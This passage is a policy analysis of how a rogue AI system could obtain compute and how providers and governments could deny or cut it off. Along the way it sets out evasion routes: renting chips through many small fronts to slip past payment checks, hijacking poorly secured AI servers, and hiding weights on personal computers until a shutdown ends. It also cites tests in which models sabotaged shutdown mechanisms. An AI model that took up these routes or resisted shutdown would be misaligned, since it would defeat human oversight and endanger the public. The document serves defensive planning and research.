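SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For H100s rented without a long contract, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a page from the cloud marketplace Akash, gives a median of about $3.39 an hour, with offers from $2 to $12. At the median, 1,000 chips cost about $2.5 million a month, and 63 cost about $156,000.

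Export licenses barely apply to this transaction, because the chips are already installed and nobody ships anything. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers data centers that supply this much compute to Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster notes that it requires a license only if the exporter has "knowledge" of that use. A rogue system's front company also needn't have any tie to China.

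Payment checks can draw on more evidence. The system needs $2.5 million every month from customers, fraud or a backer, and banks already look for unexplained money. It could attract less attention by opening 125 accounts and renting one server through each, so that each account spent about $20,000 a month, as a small startup might. To catch this, cloud companies would have to notice that the accounts shared a payer or ran the same software, and share what they found with each other.

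The system might also earn the money through honest work. At the median price, renting 63 chips costs $214 an hour. They can handle many tasks at once, so ten simultaneous tasks that each paid $22 an hour would cover the rent.

For part of 2026, the chip shortage may have been a better barrier than any rule. SemiAnalysis found on-demand chips of every type sold out, so even a well-funded new customer could have struggled to find 1,000 of them. Planners can't count on the shortage lasting.

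### The customer checks that exist

The United States seems to have no general rule that makes cloud companies verify their customers the way banks must. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, it would require identity checks, monitoring and reporting by American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. The proposal was based on two executive orders, one of which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted. According to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, written in 2026 by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, the final version was still pending and would give providers another year to comply. The proposal also targets foreign customers, so it would do less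 to stop a system posing as an American business.

On paper, a Chinese data center with licensed H200s has a clearer duty to know who is using its chips than an American data center does. The January 2026 rule on H200 exports (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users, and license applicants must list any remote users located or headquartered in eight countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

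Congress has two relevant bills. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the remote-access bill mentioned earlier passed the House 369–22 in January. Latham & Watkins reported that it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Both bills target China, but voluntary reporting could still help against a rogue system if it also covered suspicious accounts with no foreign connection.

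Nvidia may be moving faster than Congress. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia now asks small clouds who their customers are, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates chips. Someone comparing those lists could spot one customer using many clouds, but how reliably would depend on how well customers' identities are verified. Nvidia has not published the requirement.

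### Taking over other people's machines

METR described this threat in 2024, before any model had carried it out from start to finish. It defined rogue replication as a distinct danger in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown (Air, Volkov et al., *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). Developers have since given the ability to self-replicate less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

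Over the same period, models got much better at it. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests covering four abilities: getting hold of the weights, setting up on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and staying in operation. On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The models had trouble with cloud companies' identity checks, though that result is now old. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), researchers gave the AI system access to the target machine, so it had to copy itself but did not need to break in.

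Air and colleagues tested both steps together. They told an agent to hack a server, take its passwords and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Neither could copy its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on its servers, so both installed Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights, small enough to run on one older data center chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts. In a further test, that model spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention after the first prompt.

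The researchers made this easy by giving each server one simple security flaw and no other defenses, and by telling the agents to attack it. In the international test, every target also had a suitable AI chip, which most computers that a hacker can break into lack. The tests are therefore better evidence of agents' ability to use a badly protected AI server than of how many such servers a rogue system would find.

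Here, the owners of AI servers have to fix known flaws quickly and watch for heavy chip use that doesn't match any of their own jobs. Limiting outgoing data helps less than it would at a developer's site, because some of the agents skipped the slow transfer and downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face, where anyone can get it.

### Finding a willing host, or buying the chips

Customer checks are useless if the owner of the data center wants the system there. A company might host it for money, and a state might host it because it wants the system's hacking or research and believes it can stay in charge. Export controls matter most in this case, because they limit how many chips a host in a restricted country can offer. But they work slowly, and a host that already has 1,000 chips can start without getting more.

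Governments can threaten a host, unlike the system itself, because a host has territory, trade and bank accounts to lose. They use the same reasoning about nuclear terrorism. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President Bush warned that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to others. That threat is believable partly because laboratories can sometimes trace nuclear material to its source. A register of chips would help in the same way, because a government that found a rogue system running on certain chips could look up who was responsible for them.

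Buying hardware is the slowest route. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) puts one H100 at $25,000 to $35,000, so 1,000 would cost $25–35 million before servers, about as much as renting the same number for 10 to 14 months at the median price. The system would also need a building, 1.2 megawatts of power and people to install everything, who might get suspicious. Sellers can ask why a company with no visible business wants so many chips, and a register would record who received them. A purchase of 63 chips is much less likely to raise questions.

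The table sets out which control matters most for each route. The deadlines are rough judgments.

| Route | Most useful control | Who must act | How fast | Sign that it has failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staying on the developer's chips | A named person for every job, and limits on agents' permissions | The developer | Within hours | Jobs or administrator accounts that nobody admits creating |
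| Renting under a false identity | Identity and payment checks that providers share | Cloud companies and banks | Before the first job starts | Separate accounts with the same payer or software |
| Taking over machines | Fast security fixes and monitoring of AI servers | The servers' owners | Within an hour to a day | Heavy chip use that matches no known job |
| Willing company or state | Export controls, a chip register and threats against the host | Governments | Weeks to months | An owner refuses inspection, or its chips stop answering location checks |
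| Buying hardware | Sellers' checks and a chip register | Chipmakers, distributors and customs | Before delivery | Chips missing from the address on record |

### Whether a system that can escape will always find chips

Some people doubt that these controls would matter, because a system clever enough to escape its developer should also be able to find chips. The July attack gives this view some support, since agents that had only a package service to work with still got administrator access at another company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

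Defenders of denial can still argue that it limits how far the system grows. Whether it does depends on n, the number of machines a copy can attack before someone removes it, and p, the chance that an attack produces a working copy. Each copy leaves n × p new ones on average, so the population grows only if n × p is above 1. In the tests by Air and colleagues, a larger Qwen model succeeded 6% of the time by the third machine in a chain, so each copy would need to attack at least 17 machines. A model that could copy itself as reliably as Opus 4.6 copied Qwen would need to attack only two.

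If an attack takes an hour, roughly the pace of the international test, and each copy attacks one machine at a time, defenders have about 17 hours to remove each copy in the first case and about 75 minutes in the second. They would have less time if copies attacked several machines at once, and more if real servers had better defenses. The supply of vulnerable machines with AI chips would eventually run out.

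The doubters are probably right about survival, because a system that needs only 63 chips, or one server for a smaller model, could find them in too many places to control. Their case is weaker for training a successor. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP would need 32,000 linked H100s, which would cost about $240 million to rent at the median price, and nobody at the data center could become suspicious during that time. The July agents were found out less than two weeks after getting online, even though their own developer wasn't looking for them. Better training methods will lower the barrier each year, so the limit on growth is also temporary.

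Between those two sizes, denying compute mainly slows a rogue system's growth. A system that spreads by hacking could double its compute in hours. If it had to rent chips instead, and each month it earned 10% more than its rent and spent the surplus on more chips, doubling would take about seven months. Each payment would also give a bank or cloud company another chance to notice it.

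## Cut off compute in an emergency

In January 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares, Spain, and dropped four hydrogen bombs. Searchers found three on land within a day. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean, and the Navy took about 80 days to recover it. The delay was embarrassing but not disastrous, because the bomb stayed where it fell.

Plans for recovering lost nuclear material assume that the emergency ends once a team finds the object and takes it away. A rogue AI system could copy itself during the search, and the chips it was using might also be running services for a hospital, a bank or the people searching for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping one component from stopping the whole process it belongs to, and adds that a shutdown plan must specify which functions have to continue by other means.

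### From one job to every machine

The table lists the options from narrow to broad. The times are rough estimates that assume whoever must act has already agreed to do so.

| Step | Who can take it | Time | What else stops | How to tell it worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop a job | The operator's staff on call | Minutes | One task | The chips go idle and the job doesn't restart |
| Close an account | The cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Everything that customer runs | Its keys stop working and no similar account appears |
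| Power down a cluster | The data center's operator | Under an hour | Every customer on those chips | The power meter drops |
| Close a provider's region | The provider | Hours | Websites, payments and records across the region | Meters drop at every site in the region |
| Disconnect networks | Many network companies, in many countries | Hours to days | Communications, including the responders' own | Traffic falls, but copies may run on unseen |
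| Destroy hardware | Armed forces | Hours to days | Power and services nearby, perhaps for months | Inspectors examine the wreckage |

None of these signs would reveal a copy running somewhere else.

The narrowest cutoffs don't need the model's cooperation. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that a model only produces output, and a separate program carries out its requests. That program is ordinary software, so staff can revoke its passwords or cut its connection whatever the model writes. Telling the model to stop is less reliable. In tests that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were contrived, and the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16% in a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks.

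Agents can also obey too readily. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Stop orders therefore need authentication, or a rogue system could forge one to switch off the defenders' AI.

A data center is easier to shut down than a nuclear reactor, because chips stop producing heat once the power is off, while reactor fuel needs cooling long after the chain reaction ends. But large data centers have backup generators, so cutting the grid supply may not stop the chips until the generators run out of fuel. Cutting the power also wipes the chips' working memory, which may hold the best evidence of where else the system has been. Staff would usually do better to disconnect the cluster from the network, save that evidence and then cut the power. The weights would still be on the drives,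 so they would also need to prevent old jobs from restarting automatically when the power returns.

### Who may give the order

A government may need to switch off machines if their owner refuses to do so or can't be found. Perez examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop anything. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover an AI system in operation. The EU requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to use it. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Vietnamese agencies can order a suspension after a serious incident. No American law written for AI lets the government halt a running system.

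On June 12, 2026, the American government improvised by using an export-control directive to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to do so. Full access to Fable returned on July 1. A cooperative company can close a service quickly, but the directive wouldn't have stopped a rogue copy running on someone else's chips.

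Perez also had two AI models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Legal authority was the missing element in 506 of the 632 cases where a stop had been possible, but for systems that acted autonomously, it was usually the technical means to stop them. New emergency powers would therefore help against a rogue system only if somebody had also built those means.

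### Hospitals, banks and the defenders' own AI

Closing a cloud region would also cut off its legitimate users, whereas seizing stolen plutonium deprives only the thief. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites for about 15 hours, even though Amazon was trying to restore service throughout. A deliberate closure would last until investigators had finished searching.

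Much of this damage is avoidable. Hospital records and bank ledgers run mostly on ordinary processors, and by the estimate cited earlier, over 80% of data center electricity goes to work other than AI. A provider that could switch off only its AI chips would keep most essential services running, though it would still interrupt those that use AI directly, such as medical scan analysis and payment fraud screening.

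Cutting off compute might also stop the defenders' own tools. Hugging Face's security team used its own AI agents to detect and stop the July 2026 intrusion. If a provider shuts down the region where such agents run, their search for the rogue system stops too. Providers could keep a reserve of chips for defenders on a separate network and agree in advance which hospitals and utilities to reconnect first.

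Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses into three classes. The mildest responses affect at most one data center, more severe ones shut down cloud regions or networks, and the most severe shut down power and industry, which could harm billions of people. He expects few cases in between, because a system that has spread beyond one data center has probably reached many. He also argues that backup supplies of food, medicine and power would make leaders more willing to order a necessary shutdown, because they would expect it to do less harm.

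### Vermeer's three last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a system that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. He chose three options that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and worldwide.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the ground sends out a pulse that induces damaging voltages in wires. The pulse peaks at 50,000 volts per meter, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be similarly shielded. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them, and covering a tenth of the world's land about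 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The pulses might also harm the power grid and people's ability to respond more than they harm the AI. Vermeer would rather cut the power to a cluster of data centers if their location is known.

**Internet shutdown.** The domain name system, which turns web addresses into numerical ones, depends on 13 root servers. Twelve organizations run them, nine of them based in the United States. Shutting down all the servers would take about a day to have much effect, because other computers store copies of the addresses. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly. The large networks that carry most traffic could stop announcing their routes, but many of them are outside American control. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned undersea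 cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the key cables would probably disrupt most traffic. None of these measures would remove a copy of the AI that was already running, and people would have to organize the rest of the response without the internet.

**Specialized AI.** Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power a rogue system needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue system. He thinks these are somewhat more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative. A hunter/killer with enough freedom to succeed might itself escape control. Its main advantage would be access to whole data centers while the rogue system had to find chips wherever it could, and defenders would lose that advantage if they had already shut the data centers down.

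Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against a system that had spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. His analysis is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers. His pessimism therefore doesn't apply to a system that defenders catch while it is still in a few known places.

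### Where officials got stuck

RAND has also tested how officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and had taken over factories, and they didn't communicate.

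Participants had the most trouble working out who was to blame. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. They also didn't know which systems to unplug, and doubted that the government could coordinate a large shutdown. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. One group realized that the agents had probably compromised the communications it needed to organize a response.

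They did identify some steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. Such steps are useful in a denial plan because a provider could start them before anyone establishes blame. But the exercises recorded what participants wanted to do, not whether it would work. In the scenario, the agents had also spread worldwide before anyone identified them, so the exercises couldn't show how much an earlier shutdown would have helped.

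### A system on three clouds and a hidden cluster

A worked example gives a rough idea of the harm delay can do. Suppose a rogue system rents 630 H100s from each of three cloud providers, enough to run ten copies of the ten-trillion-weight model at each. Two more copies run on 126 H100s in an unregistered cluster. Each rented group can send data at 10 gigabits per second, and the unregistered cluster at 1.

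Provider A has an emergency agreement with the government and acts in an hour. Provider B waits six hours for its lawyers, and Provider C, which is abroad, takes a day. Investigators need ten days to find the cluster. The last two columns show how much work the system does in the meantime and how many copies of its 5-terabyte weights file it could send to storage elsewhere.

| Site | Hours until cut off | Work done (copies × hours) | Weights files sent out |
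| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider A | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Provider B | 6 | 60 | 5.4 |
| Provider C | 24 | 240 | 21.6 |
| Hidden cluster | 240 | 480 | 21.6 |

Each hour of delay at one provider gives the system ten copy-hours of work and lets it send out nine-tenths of a weights file. If all three providers had acted within 20 minutes, the system could not have sent out one complete file across all three. The hidden cluster has only 6% of the chips but does more work than the three providers' chips combined because it runs for much longer.

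Cutting off the system at one provider might warn it, so defenders may prefer to cut it off at all three at once. By this count, waiting to do so would let fewer files out in total than having each provider act as soon as it can, but only if the joint cutoff comes within about ten hours.

The example leaves out growth. If the system could double its chips every six hours, it would have 16 times as many by the time Provider C acted.

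It also assumes that each provider knows which account to close. A provider that didn't might have to shut down a region with, say, 100,000 H100s to stop 630. At the median rental price given earlier, it would lose about $340,000 an hour in rent, not counting harm to customers. An unsure provider could first limit a suspicious account's outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second. At that speed, the three providers would have let out about 2% of one file in total, and an innocent customer would have suffered only a slow connection.

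### When to switch the chips back on

In this example, defenders might have to look for almost 50 stored files after the last chip was shut off. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting a shutdown too early could undo what it achieved, because a system could split its weights among many personal computers and leave behind a small program that monitored the news and reassembled the model once the restrictions ended. He recommends keeping restrictions in place until investigators have confirmed that the threat is gone, and restarting data centers in a limited "safe mode".

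Nobody can prove that no copy of the rogue system exists anywhere, so a plan needs a more modest test for reopening a region. Officials might reopen it once its operator has wiped or replaced the drives, issued new passwords and accounted for every running job. They could then raise the limits on outgoing data in stages and keep watching for large groups of chips doing work that nobody has requested.

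### What has to exist beforehand

Barnett and colleagues rate controls at the data center, including kill switches for its chips, as technologically ready, but give a low rating to any monitoring of personal computers. In an appendix on emergencies, they describe shutting down a system confined to data centers as relatively straightforward, whereas one that had spread across personal computers might be impossible to shut down or even track down. They therefore want cloud companies, online banks and freelance work sites to verify their customers in advance, so that fewer of these services are open to a rogue system.

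The "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would not fill this gap, because it is designed to block large training runs and it will be years before many chips have expiring licenses.

Most of what the three providers needed cost less than new hardware. Each needed a current list of who was using which chips, a contact with authority to act at any hour, and a way to confirm that a stop order was genuine. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop a system at every point where someone could halt it, backed by emergency powers over cloud infrastructure. Regulators could test compliance with unannounced drills that time how long a provider takes to find and isolate a harmless test job.
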